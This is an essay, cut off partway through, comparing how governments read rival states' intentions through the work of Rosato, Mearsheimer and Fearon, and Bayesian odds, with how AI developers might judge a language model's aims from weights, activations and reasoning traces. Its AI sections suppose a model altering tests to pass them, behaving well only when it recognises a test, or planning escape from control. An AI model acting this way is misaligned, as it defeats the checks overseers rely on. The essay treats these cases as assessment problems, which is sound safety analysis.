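# Reading the Intentions of Rival States and of AI Systems Open to Inspection

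## What an assessor needs in order to know another actor's intentions

Assessing intentions means judging what another actor plans to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Governments make such judgements about rival states, and scholars of international relations disagree about whether anyone outside a government can make them with confidence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to face a related problem with their own systems. A system might pursue aims that conflict with those its developer intended, and it might behave well only until it is strong enough not to need to. Governments and AI developers can examine quite different kinds of evidence.

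In their annual threat report, published in March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for bringing the island under their control, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies also judged that the Chinese military was making "steady but uneven" progress on the forces it would need to capture the island. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the agencies did not explain in the public version how they had reached their view of Beijing's plans. Presumably they relied, as such agencies usually do, on military exercises, weapons programmes, speeches and any secrets they could steal.

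A company that has just trained a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, may have to decide whether to let it work unsupervised on the company's software. The company has the model's training texts, every number inside the model, and a record of what the model wrote during testing. It can also run the model ten thousand times on the same request, changing one word each time, while an American analyst can do nothing similar with the Chinese leadership.

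### Intentions, goals and capabilities

In a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, University of Notre Dame political scientist Sebastian Rosato defines a state's intentions as its plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. This report widens the definition slightly to cover AI systems as well, and uses "intention" to mean what an actor plans to do.

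An actor's intentions follow from its goal, the outcome it is trying to bring about, but one goal is compatible with many intentions. Policymakers in Washington generally accept that China's goal is unification with Taiwan, but it is harder to tell whether Beijing plans to use force, and when. Rosato makes the same point about states that want only to be safe. Such a state may plan to live peacefully beside its rivals or to eliminate them. Similarly, an AI model whose goal is to get its code through a set of tests may plan to write correct code or to alter the tests.

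People often confuse capability, which is what an actor is able to do, with intention. Late in 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. The Star took the March assessment as an apparent retreat from that position. But according to Reuters, the Pentagon was describing an ability, along with options for using force if needed. A state can get ready to fight by a certain date without planning to fight then, so both statements could be true.

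John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, writes in *The Gathering Storm* (2010) that an assessor can see and count a state's military capabilities but not its intentions, which are in the minds of decision makers. Capabilities are harder to assess than he suggests. Rostoks (2017), in *Identifying intentions*, cites research showing that before both world wars the European great powers misjudged whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Officials also seem to look beyond capabilities. The ten senior Latvian decision-makers Rostoks interviewed about Russia treated its military power as crucial evidence of its intentions, but they also considered its domestic politics and its record of breaking international norms.

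Rosato separates an actor's present intentions, the plans it holds now, from its future intentions, the plans it will hold after it has had reason to reconsider. New leaders may take office, or current leaders may change their minds when the balance of power shifts. A conditional plan is a present intention even though it concerns a later event, so China's standing threat to use force if it judges this necessary counts as one. What an unknown successor to China's current leaders will want in 2035 is a future intention, and spies may be unable to discover it because it may not exist yet.

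Definitions of intentions also differ in a way that will matter for AI. In his longer article, as Rostoks quotes it, Rosato defines intentions as the actions a state "plans to take" under certain circumstances. Robert Jervis, whose work of the 1970s shaped the study of perception in foreign policy, wrote of the actions an actor "will undertake" under given circumstances. These definitions can easily lead to different conclusions. A government might have no plan to attack its neighbour and sincerely expect never to do so, but still attack if a particular crisis arose. It would have no intention of attacking under Rosato's definition, but it would under Jervis's, whether or not its leaders knew it. Jervis's definition is predictive because it concerns what the actor would do and makes no claim about what anyone is thinking.

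### Why uncertainty matters between states

Intentions matter so much in the study of world politics because states live under anarchy. In this field, anarchy means that no authority stands above states that they could turn to for help, not that there is chaos, as Mearsheimer explains in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*. Structural realism is the theory that states compete because they live under anarchy and cannot be sure of one another's intentions. A state has no higher authority to call on if it misjudges a dangerous neighbour, so it arms itself and looks for allies. The neighbour sees the arms and does the same.

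In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer argues that anarchy and the wish to survive are not enough to make states compete. On his reading, Kenneth Waltz, who gave structural realism its best-known form, derived competition from these two premises alone. But if survival were all that any state wanted, and every state knew it, none would have a reason to fear the others. The theory also needs the assumption that some state might be aggressive and that the others cannot rule this out. Mearsheimer says that anyone who could show that states can communicate their intentions to each other would deal his theory "a mortal blow". Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends the assumption by arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions.

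Unlike rival states, a developer and its model are not in a state of anarchy, at least at first, because the developer can retrain the model or switch it off. This makes a mistaken judgement about the model's intentions easier to survive, provided that the developer notices the mistake while those controls still work.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. The input represents a piece of text, and the output gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network multiplies and adds numbers through many layers, using fixed values called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which determine how it responds to any given text.

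Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values. The developer feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm then adjusts each weight to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text fluently. The developer next trains it on examples of how a helpful assistant responds, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some attempts at a task over others. Training data, in the broad sense, includes the texts, examples, tasks and scores.

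No one writes a goal into the weights at any stage. The developer chooses the data and the scoring, and the algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies score well on that data. If altering the tests earns as high a score as writing correct code, training can strengthen the habit of altering tests, and the developer may not find out until later.

Running the finished model is simpler. The network takes a user's text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay as training left them. The weights are something like a person's settled character and the activations like their thoughts on a particular afternoon, but this is only a rough comparison.

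Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model generates the trace one token at a time, like any other text. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the trace can influence the answer, but it is not guaranteed to be a full account of the computation behind that answer.

The developer can examine four things that have no close equivalent in the assessment of a state: training data, weights, activations and reasoning traces. It cannot read the model's aims with certainty from any of them. Interpretability is the study of what weights and activations represent and compute. Its tools include probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to recognise a concept in a model's activations. Outsiders often have less to examine than the developer. A customer or regulator may see only the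 model's finished answers unless the developer publishes the weights or gives them access.

### Whether models and states have intentions

Some people who work on machine learning object to describing a language model as having intentions. They see the model as a statistical artefact with error rates, known weaknesses and behaviour that varies with conditions. They argue that intention is a concept from the study of human beings that may correspond to nothing in the network, and that applying it to a model is like saying that a thermostat wants the room warm. On this view, the useful work is measuring what the system does across a wide range of realistic conditions, and any story about its reasons is a hypothesis at best.

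The objection has some force against a rich notion of intention. *What is an intention?* (Yaffe, 2022) describes the dominant view among philosophers, that intentions are mental representations of future states and are subject to their own norms of rationality. Intentions spare people from reopening questions they have already settled, and let them coordinate with their own later selves and with one another. It is an open question whether anything inside a language model fits that description.

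Jervis's predictive notion of intention requires much less. In this sense, a model's intentions are what it would do under given circumstances. The objectors want to measure the same thing, which they call "behaviour under conditions", so the comparison with states can proceed on that basis. The worry about concealment can also be stated in these terms. A model that hides its aims, at a minimum, behaves differently when its input suggests that someone is checking than when it does not, and the difference favours some outcome its developers would reject.

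Talk of goals is also useful under the predictive notion. No developer can test every condition, and the ones that matter most, such as real access to money or to the company's own servers, are among the hardest to stage. An assessor therefore has to extrapolate, and attributing a goal is a compact way to do so. Suppose a model has twice altered a test that its code could not pass. An assessor who attributes this to the goal of passing the tests will expect the model to exploit other loopholes that no one has tried yet. The record of two altered tests would not support that expectation on its own. The attribution may be wrong, and new experiments can show if it is.

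States raise a similar difficulty, which scholars of international relations have mostly accepted. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, a review of Rosato's later book, asks how a concept that belongs to individual minds can apply to a state, and whether the minds of several leaders add up to the mind of the state in any useful sense. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer (2013), in *Introduction*, observe that philosophers and psychologists have lately given collective intentions more attention, but that hardly settles what a government intends when its ministers disagree. Rosato's working answer is to look at the few people who hold the plans about force, which is a sensible enough convention. Anyone who accepts it for states because it helps to predict what they do has no obvious reason to reject a similar convention for models.

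### How far a piece of evidence should move the assessor

Suppose an assessor puts the chance that some actor is hostile at 20%. The odds that it is benign are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a belief should change in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of benign after the evidence = odds of benign before × (probability of the evidence if benign ÷ probability of the evidence if hostile)

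The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the actor is benign than if it is hostile. A ratio of 1 leaves the assessor's estimate unchanged.

Donald Trump has said that Xi Jinping told him China would not attack Taiwan while Trump was in office, though Reuters notes that Beijing has never confirmed this. How much such a statement should reassure an assessor depends on how much more likely benign actors are to make it than hostile ones. As an illustration, if benign actors make it 90% of the time and hostile actors 60% of the time, since they lose little by doing so, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If the odds that the actor is benign start at 4 to 1, they rise to 6 to 1, and the chance of hostility falls from 20% to about 14%.

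Suppose that instead of making the statement, the actor performs an act that benign actors perform just as often, 90% of the time, but hostile ones perform only 5% of the time. The ratio is then 18, the odds that the actor is benign become 72 to 1, and the chance that it is hostile drops to about 1.4%. Scholars call such an act a costly signal if hostile actors avoid it because they would lose too much by it.

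Benign actors produce the evidence 90% of the time in both cases, so the results differ only because hostile actors produce it at different rates. Raising the benign rate would barely help. Even if every benign actor made the friendly statement, the chance of hostility would still be about 13%. An assessor who wants to be reassured should therefore focus less on whether the evidence fits a benign actor, which it usually does, and more on how often a hostile one would have produced it.

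By the same figures, silence can change the odds more than the statement does. Benign actors withhold the statement 10% of the time and hostile ones 40%, so silence lowers the odds that an actor is benign to even. Words that require no sacrifice can also be informative for another reason. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a target can learn from a threat because the state making it knows that it may change how others see its intentions, and chooses to threaten anyway.

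Repeated friendly statements add less evidence when they share a source. If three such statements were independent, the assessor could multiply the odds that the actor is friendly by 1.5 three times, which would bring the chance of hostility down to about 7%. But if all three come from a single decision to sound friendly, the second and third add almost nothing. This matters for language models, because a developer can collect a million reassuring answers in an afternoon, all from the same weights.

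### Four tests for the evidence

Bayes' rule tells an assessor what to do with the probabilities and is silent on where to find them. Four questions help to judge any particular piece of evidence about a state or a model:

1. Can the assessor get it?
2. Does it express an intention at all?
3. Would a hostile actor produce the same evidence?
4. Will the reading still hold later?

An AI developer seems to have far better access to its model than a state has to a rival's plans. Rosato stresses that even in open democracies, a few people keep the plans for using force against major rivals to themselves and can lie if pressed. The developer has the model's weights on its own machines. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and in practice the developer can have them without being able to interpret them, much as a state can intercept a coded telegram without being able to read it.

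A captured document can also mislead. Armies plan for wars that no leader intends to start, so a rival's genuine war plan may show only that its general staff prepares for contingencies. A model that writes a detailed plan for escaping its developer's control may be expressing an aim, or it may be writing a thriller that a user requested. A benign actor is about as likely as a hostile one to produce such evidence, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1, no matter how secret the source was.

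The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the rate at which hostile actors perform the reassuring act, and that rate can change. Once a hostile state learns that its rivals take some act as proof of good faith, it has more reason to perform that act. If the rate rose from 5% to 45%, the ratio would fall from 18 to 2 and the chance of hostility would be 11%, only slightly lower than after the friendly statement. A model that could recognise a test would pose the same problem, since both a benign model and a patient hostile one would behave well during the test.

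Even an excellent reading of an actor's intentions becomes outdated. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a benign actor has a 5% chance of turning hostile in any year and that hostile actors never turn back. After five years without fresh evidence, the actor whose chance of being hostile had fallen to 1.4% would have a chance of about 24%, which is higher than the 20% the assessor began with. A state's intentions can shift in this way because its leaders and circumstances change. A model's weights do not change until somebody trains it again, so a sound reading of them should not become outdated in the same way. But the text the model receives and the powers its users give it do change, and developers often replace their models, sometimes within months.

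## Assessing a rival state: why pessimists find the evidence insufficient

Structural realists usually treat uncertainty about intentions as a premise. It is one of five in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer's fullest statement of his theory. The Wilson Center's summary of his talk on the book, also titled *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, lists them: all states live under anarchy, have some ability to attack, can never be certain of one another's long-term intentions, value survival above everything else, and calculate rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that states fear each other and that each is safest when it is the most powerful. Slenzok (2025) explains in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism* that, on this theory, states would adopt offensive strategies even if none of them had predatory aims, because none could be certain of the others' intentions.

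Rosato tries to prove what Mearsheimer assumes. In his 2014/15 article and his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he defends intentions pessimism, the view that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers have benign intentions. He calls the opposing view, that they sometimes can, intentions optimism. Rosato is claiming more than Mearsheimer's premise requires, because confidence takes less evidence than certainty. In the chapter *Against Optimism*, he examines the evidence that optimists rely on, from firsthand information to forecasts of what a state will want later.

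### Firsthand access and espionage

An assessor would most like to hear a rival's leaders deliberate in private. Rosato thinks this almost never happens, because so few people know the plans for using force. Even an insider who talks may not help much. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, privately told the CBS correspondent Richard Hottelet that Moscow would meet Western concessions with further demands. Litvinov knew far more than any foreign diplomat, but Stalin had dismissed him as foreign minister in 1939. Hottelet had no way to tell whether he was hearing Stalin's plan or the opinion of a disappointed official.

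Espionage is the closest a state comes to inspecting a rival. Spies and intercepted messages can reveal what the rival's leaders write to each other, when they have less reason to distort the truth. Such documents can settle some questions. A genuine order to attack on a given date is strong evidence of hostility, because a peaceful government would almost never issue one. A secret budget can show that a government has a weapons programme it denies having.

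Evidence that a rival is benign is harder for spies to obtain. The assessor usually has to rely on finding no plan of attack in the stolen files, and a plan may exist in files it didn't obtain. Suppose spies would find a hostile rival's plan one time in three. They would then find nothing every time if the rival is benign and two times in three if it is hostile, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as for the friendly statement in the earlier example. If they would find a hostile rival's plan nine times in ten, the ratio for finding nothing would be 10, and a 20% chance of hostility would fall to about 2.4%. But an intelligence service rarely knows what share of the important files it is seeing, and a rival that suspects a leak can plant false papers.

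Even if an analyst finds a rival's plan, whether the rival carries it out may depend on events. *Confronting Another Axis* (2024) reports that Moscow began to plan an invasion of Yugoslavia after its communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948 and survived attempts to kill or overthrow him. Both the Soviet government and the CIA analysts studying it foresaw that an invasion could bring in the Western powers and risk a general war. Moscow never invaded. An analyst with a copy of the plan would have known that Moscow was considering force, but not whether Stalin would take the risk, which he may not have decided himself.

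Analysts who see the same secret intelligence can also disagree about what it shows. In 1976 the CIA opened its classified material on the Soviet Union to a panel of outside experts called Team B, who concluded that the agency had taken too mild a view of Soviet aims.

In his Belfer Center brief, Rosato points out that scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to be safe or to dominate Europe, even though they have much better access than spies, can read the archives and know how events turned out. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examines how British and American officials read Nazi and Soviet intentions in her 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, but she does not try to judge which officials were right. She writes that she would first have to establish what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be.

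These disputes are about goals and beliefs, but archives have settled many narrower questions about plans. Hitler's directive of December 1940, which survives, plainly orders preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union. A spy who photographed it that month could have told Stalin what he most needed to know. Stolen documents can reveal a decision to attack, but they seldom rule one out.

### Declarations, interests and domestic character

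Without firsthand information, an assessor has to infer intentions from indirect evidence. Governments publish many declarations in defence reports, military doctrines and strategy papers. Rosato objects that a government planning aggression will try to appear peaceful so that its victims relax. He adds that a peaceful government may also hide its plans, or appear aggressive to deter attackers. Belligerent statements are therefore ambiguous too, and an assessor who discounts only friendly ones will end up too suspicious.

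Scholars are now having this argument about China. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, in *What Does China Want?*, take Chinese official statements as evidence that Beijing's intentions have stayed the same. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, reply that even if Beijing's goals are constant, it has become more active and more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. If they are right, a government's official statements can stay the same for twenty years while its plans change.

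An assessor might infer a rival's intentions from its goals rather than its statements. Many argue that states seeking security tend to be peaceful and states seeking hegemony tend to be aggressive. Rosato answers that a state's goal is hard to establish and that even a state seeking only security may plan to attack.

Other optimists look at a state's ideology and form of government. They argue that states that share an ideology trust each other, and that democracies are peaceful because voters restrain their leaders. A hostile government would struggle to fake decades of elections, but Rosato argues that a state can have these traits and still plan aggression. Nationalism, which he considers the most powerful modern political ideology, leads states to pursue their own interests even when they share other beliefs. Democratic leaders can use their privileged information and authority over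 security to get the policies they want.

Rosato's evidence on this point is weaker than his reasoning. His most striking example is the First World War, in which he says Germany fought four other liberal great powers. Many scholars would not call the Germany of 1914 liberal, because the Kaiser appointed the chancellor and commanded the army. Rosato also says that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, but this does not answer the narrower and better-known claim that democracies rarely fight one another.

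### Arms, institutions and past conduct

Scrapping weapons should be more informative than making a speech, because an aggressor would give up something it needs. Rosato replies that great powers have rarely done it on a meaningful scale. Deep cuts may leave a state vulnerable and make it look irresolute, so even a benign state has reason to avoid them. An assessor might learn a good deal from deep cuts but will seldom see any, and a benign state is nearly as likely as a hostile one not to make them.

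A less drastic way to signal good intentions is to buy mainly defensive weapons. In *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer grants that this would work in theory, but says that in practice it is hard to tell defence from offence. Rosato cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, where governments failed to agree on the distinction. Even fortifications can help an attacker. The wall that Germany built along its western border in the late 1930s made it safer to send the army east. Great powers also need a mixture of weapons for their several missions, so their purchases are a poor guide to any single plan.

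Joining an institution that forbids aggression demands even less of a state. Rosato says that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations did not explicitly require members to renounce force and did not allow penalties for breaking the rules. The first claim is too strong for the United Nations, whose charter forbids the threat or use of force. The second is more accurate, since each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself. The Concert, through which the European powers consulted on disputes, evidently did not commit its members to peace. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it was still at work in debates over the Balkans in the months before war broke out in 1914.

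Hostile states can cooperate in more substantial ways too. Mearsheimer recalls that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact in August 1939 and were still trading heavily in the summer of 1941, shortly before Hitler attacked. A Soviet assessor who judged Germany by its trade and the pact would have found many apparent signs of good faith.

Rosato accepts that past behaviour can be informative if the same leader still has the same goals and faces the same conditions at home and abroad, but he thinks this is rarely true for long. His standard is demanding, because people often predict one another successfully even when some circumstances have changed. It is more useful to ask whether the changes affect the state's reasons for behaving well in the past.

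### Clues in combination

Optimists can concede that each clue is weak and still argue that many clues together are strong evidence. Ten independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of peaceful intentions, have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to reduce a 20% chance of hostility to about 0.4%. Rosato rejects this argument too, and the best reason to reject it is that the clues may not be independent. A government trying to lull its neighbours can order friendly speeches, sign a treaty and invite foreign generals to watch its exercises, all as part of one deception.

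But a deception gets harder to maintain as it widens, because more officials have to know about it or be fooled by it, and some of the necessary acts require the state to give something up. Varied evidence should therefore count for more than many speeches, even if it counts for less than the simple multiplication suggests.

Real assessors do not simply multiply ratios. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: Britain before the Second World War, and the United States under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Her evidence fitted her theory of selective attention better than theories in which observers focus on costly acts or armaments. In her account, intelligence agencies prioritise military inventories, which they are organised to count, while political leaders give great weight to vivid impressions, especially from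 meeting their opponents. Officials who start out hawkish may dismiss a costly concession as a trick or a sign of economic trouble. Two observers can therefore disagree as much after seeing new evidence as they did before.

This supports Rosato's prediction that governments will keep mistrusting each other, but not quite his explanation. If officials ignore good evidence, part of the problem is how they assess evidence, and better methods could reduce it.

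### Why a correct reading expires

Rosato considers all these difficulties minor beside the problem of future intentions. Even a state that knew a rival's present plans could not know its later ones. He lists changes of leader, shifts in power, new technologies and new alliances among the reasons a government might revise its plans. Mearsheimer calls future intentions "simply unknowable". Kirshner, in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, describes a wider uncertainty, in which states not only have difficulty reading one another but also do not know what will happen next.

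This argument applies even when a government is honest. If it opened all its archives to a rival and sincerely promised peace, the rival would still be uncertain about the next government's intentions.

But an assessor who knows that a state's intentions could change still doesn't know how likely that is. In the earlier example, a benign actor had a 5% chance of turning hostile each year, and a 1.4% chance of hostility grew to about 24% in five years. With a yearly chance of 0.5%, it would reach only about 4% over the same period. Rosato gives good reasons why states change their plans, but he would need at least a rough rate of change to show that a favourable reading becomes worthless before anyone can use it.

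The time available to respond also matters. A state that watches its rival continuously needs its judgment of the rival's intentions to stay accurate only for as long as it would take to prepare for a change. When Hitler came to power in 1933, a treaty still limited Germany's army to 100,000 men on paper, and he needed more than six years to be ready for a European war. His neighbours could see the army growing, though they were slow to act. Surprise is a greater danger when the rival is already strong enough to attack and only has to change its mind.

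### Germany and Russia under Bismarck

Rosato tests his theory on five relationships that optimists regard as examples of trust. He argues that in each, the two sides were acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. This is a serious test because if mistrust prevailed even in these cases, it probably prevailed elsewhere.

The earliest case is German-Russian relations from 1871 to 1890, when Otto von Bismarck directed German foreign policy. The two governments had unusually good access to each other. Kaiser Wilhelm I was the uncle of Tsar Alexander II, and each monarch kept an officer from the other's army in his personal entourage. In *The Nightmare of Coalitions*, a passage from his memoirs, Bismarck recalled fearing that other powers would combine against Germany. He thought France was the greatest threat and wanted to keep it isolated through friendly relations with Russia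 and Austria-Hungary.

Russia's leaders nevertheless had grounds for doubt. In 1875, after a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight, Russia and Britain both pressed Germany not to attack France. In 1876 the tsar asked, through the German general at his court, whether Germany would stay neutral if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. Bismarck would not promise neutrality. Two years later he presided over a congress in Berlin at which Russia had to give up much of what it had won in a war against the Ottoman Empire, and many Russians blamed him. In 1879 Germany made a secret alliance with Austria-Hungary to defend against a Russian attack.

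Germany and Russia still made agreements. In the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. The exceptions covered the wars that each had most reason to worry about. That winter, with Russian troops gathering in Poland, senior German generals urged a preventive war, but Bismarck refused. Germany enlarged its peacetime army in 1887 and its wartime reserves in 1888.

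So the mistrust was real, even between governments that exchanged promises in secret, with no public to impress. Its extent is harder to infer from armaments. Germany's leaders justified the army increase of 1887 mainly by pointing to France, but the same regiments could have been used against Russia. Bismarck also resisted the generals who wanted war, so whatever doubts he had about Russia did not lead him to assume the worst and attack first.

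The case supports the argument about future intentions more clearly. *The War Scare of 1875* stresses that the Kaiser had the final say and could replace Bismarck at will. In 1890 a new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, did so, and his government let the Reinsurance Treaty lapse. The New York Review of Books describes exaggerated fears in Paris and St Petersburg after Bismarck's departure that Britain would join Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy. By 1894 France and Russia were allies. Even a Russian diplomat who understood Bismarck's intentions perfectly in 1889 could not have relied on that knowledge a year later, because Bismarck was no longer in office.

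### The end of the Cold War

When Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, the superpowers could already photograph each other's missile sites from space and knew a great deal about each other's forces. Rosato's chapter *The End of the Cold War* examines how officials on both sides interpreted what Gorbachev did next. It covers his early unilateral gestures, his search for a "grand compromise" on arms, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and force cuts in Europe. Rosato finds acute uncertainty on both sides in every episode.

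Gorbachev's early gestures were easy to doubt. In April 1985 he froze the deployment of missiles aimed at Western Europe, but the Soviet Union already had hundreds in place. The 1987 treaty gave Washington more evidence of Soviet intentions. Both sides agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors watch. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 and the United States more than 800. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut his armed forces by half a million men and to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

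American leaders reacted differently. Reagan, who had once called the Soviet Union an evil empire, said in Moscow in May 1988 that he had been talking about another time. The following January, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble in the Western alliance. Soviet leaders also mistrusted the United States. They feared that Reagan's planned missile defences would allow it to strike first and then block a weakened retaliation. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev told him at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 that he could not take the offer seriously.

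The United States kept developing missile defences, first flew the B-2 stealth bomber in 1989, and began deploying a new submarine missile, the Trident II, in 1990. Rosato concludes that neither side came close to trusting the other in the last two years of the Cold War, but that only the United States continued to compete, because the Soviet Union could not afford to. Mearsheimer also explains the outcome by capabilities, arguing that Gorbachev never managed to signal benign intentions and that the relationship changed because the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe collapsed, followed by the Soviet Union itself. Optimists, by contrast, treat the Soviet concessions as costly signals that gradually persuaded Washington.

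New American weapons are poor evidence of what the US government believed in 1989. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop, so the B-2 bomber, which first flew that year, reflected the fears of the late 1970s and early 1980s. A government that was becoming less afraid might well have finished it anyway. Officials' statements are better evidence, but those of Reagan and Scowcroft conflict, and the US government may not have held a single belief.

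### Does competition follow from uncertainty?

Slenzok accuses Mearsheimer of moving between two claims. Mearsheimer usually says that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, which Slenzok considers obviously true, but he also says that intentions are ultimately unknowable. Investors are never sure what customers will want, yet many forecast it well enough to make a profit. Canadians likewise know, though without certainty, that the United States will not overrun them any time soon.

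Slenzok also sees a contradiction in Mearsheimer's assumption that rational states take account of each other's preferences. Slenzok argues that if preferences are unknowable, states cannot do this, and if they are knowable, benign states can show that they are benign. The contradiction does not follow, because a government might know enough about a rival to predict its response to a blockade but not enough to rule out an attack.

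Rosato's claim is about how confident states can be of a rival's intentions, so he does not treat uncertain intentions as unknowable. But most of his arguments show only that a hostile state *could* produce the same evidence as a benign one. The evidence would be worthless only if hostile states produced it just as often. Rosato makes a good case that many familiar signs of peaceful intent have likelihood ratios not far above 1, but this does not rule out evidence that shifts the odds. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, disagreed with him about how much states can learn from such evidence.

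Even if Rosato is right, uncertainty about a rival's intentions is not enough to justify competition. Suppose a state that failed to arm against a hostile neighbour would lose 20 times what it would spend on arming. It should then arm if the chance of hostility is above 1 in 20, or 5%. It should therefore arm at 14% but not at 1.4%, although it is uncertain in both cases. The threshold depends on the stakes and on how the neighbour would respond, because an arms build-up that frightens a benign neighbour does harm beyond the expense of the weapons.

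Slight uncertainty about a rival's intentions leads to competition only if a state acts as if the worst were true. Slenzok, drawing on Shiping Tang, a scholar of international relations, describes this rule as a sixth assumption that the other five do not imply. Tang's *Fear in International Politics* argues that there are two basic positions on how to cope with fear of others' intentions, and that neither can be deduced from the other assumptions of the theories that adopt them. Slenzok thinks the worst-case rule really rests on the idea that survival is infinitely valuable. If a loss is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it justifies any sacrifice to prevent it.

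Mearsheimer does not reason like this about actual cases. When asked in the 2006 interview whether his theory justified preventive war against Iraq, he agreed that one can never be absolutely certain about the future. But he had preferred containment, even if that meant living with Iraqi nuclear weapons, because he expected a war to be far worse. He also thought it highly unlikely that Iraq would give such weapons to terrorists, since it would lose control of them and risk an American attack. He based this fairly confident prediction about a hostile government on its interests and on American power rather than on knowledge of its private plans.

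The worst-case rule can also lead a state into danger. Slenzok notes that only the American bid succeeded among the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses. Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II and under Hitler, and imperial Japan were all defeated. A state that cared only about survival would have to weigh that record against its fear of a rival.

The pessimists' strongest argument is the more modest one that misjudging another great power can be catastrophic, so even a small chance of hostility may justify some arms and alliances. This can explain much ordinary security competition, but it does not justify Rosato's prediction that intense rivalry between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise. His own cases include states that stopped competing without coming to trust their rivals. Irfan observes that Rosato attributes both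 Britain's retreat from competition with the United States around 1900 and the Soviet Union's at the end of the Cold War to a lack of resources. Irfan doubts that the late Soviet Union still counted as a great power, but Britain certainly did. It had more pressing rivals closer to home and lacked the resources to compete with every state it mistrusted.

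## Assessing a rival state: how optimists say intentions can be read

Optimists can agree with Rosato that a hostile state could imitate most of the usual signs of peaceful intent. They rely on the few that are costly signals. The idea of a costly signal entered the study of war largely through work on a different problem, how a state convinces a rival that it is willing to fight.

### Why free statements carry so little information

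James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational governments ever go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer. They may fail to find it because each knows things the other doesn't, such as how ready its army is or how much it cares about the disputed territory. Asking is the obvious remedy, and Fearon wonders why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

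He answers with a simple model. State A can seize some disputed territory, and state B must then accept the loss or go to war. A does not know how much B wants to avoid war. If A seizes more, it gains more if B gives way, but B is more likely to fight. Before A moves, B can announce which interests it would fight for.

If A took less territory after a firm announcement than after a mild one, every B would make the firm announcement, including a B that would never fight, because B gives up nothing by making it. A knows this, so it ignores the announcement and seizes what it would have seized anyway. The risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Scholars call such statements cheap talk, and a promise of peace has the same weakness as a threat.

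Fearon allows for exceptions. If two states deal with each other often enough in similar situations, each may keep its word to protect its reputation. A government can also put something at stake when it speaks, and he lists five common ways to do so: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making commitments at home that would be politically painful to break.

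For Fearon, a signal is credible only if its cost might deter a less resolved state from sending it. Expense alone does not meet this condition, since a government planning an attack would pay for a lavish state visit if it put its victim at ease. Mobilising troops can meet it because mobilisation creates a risk of war, which a bluffing state is more anxious to avoid. But a state that isn't bluffing must run the same risk to be believed. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove the danger of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

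### What a hostile state would refuse to give up

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd applies the same reasoning to a state that wants its rival to trust it. He defines a trustworthy state as one that prefers lasting cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperative rival, and an untrustworthy state as one with the opposite preference. His central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

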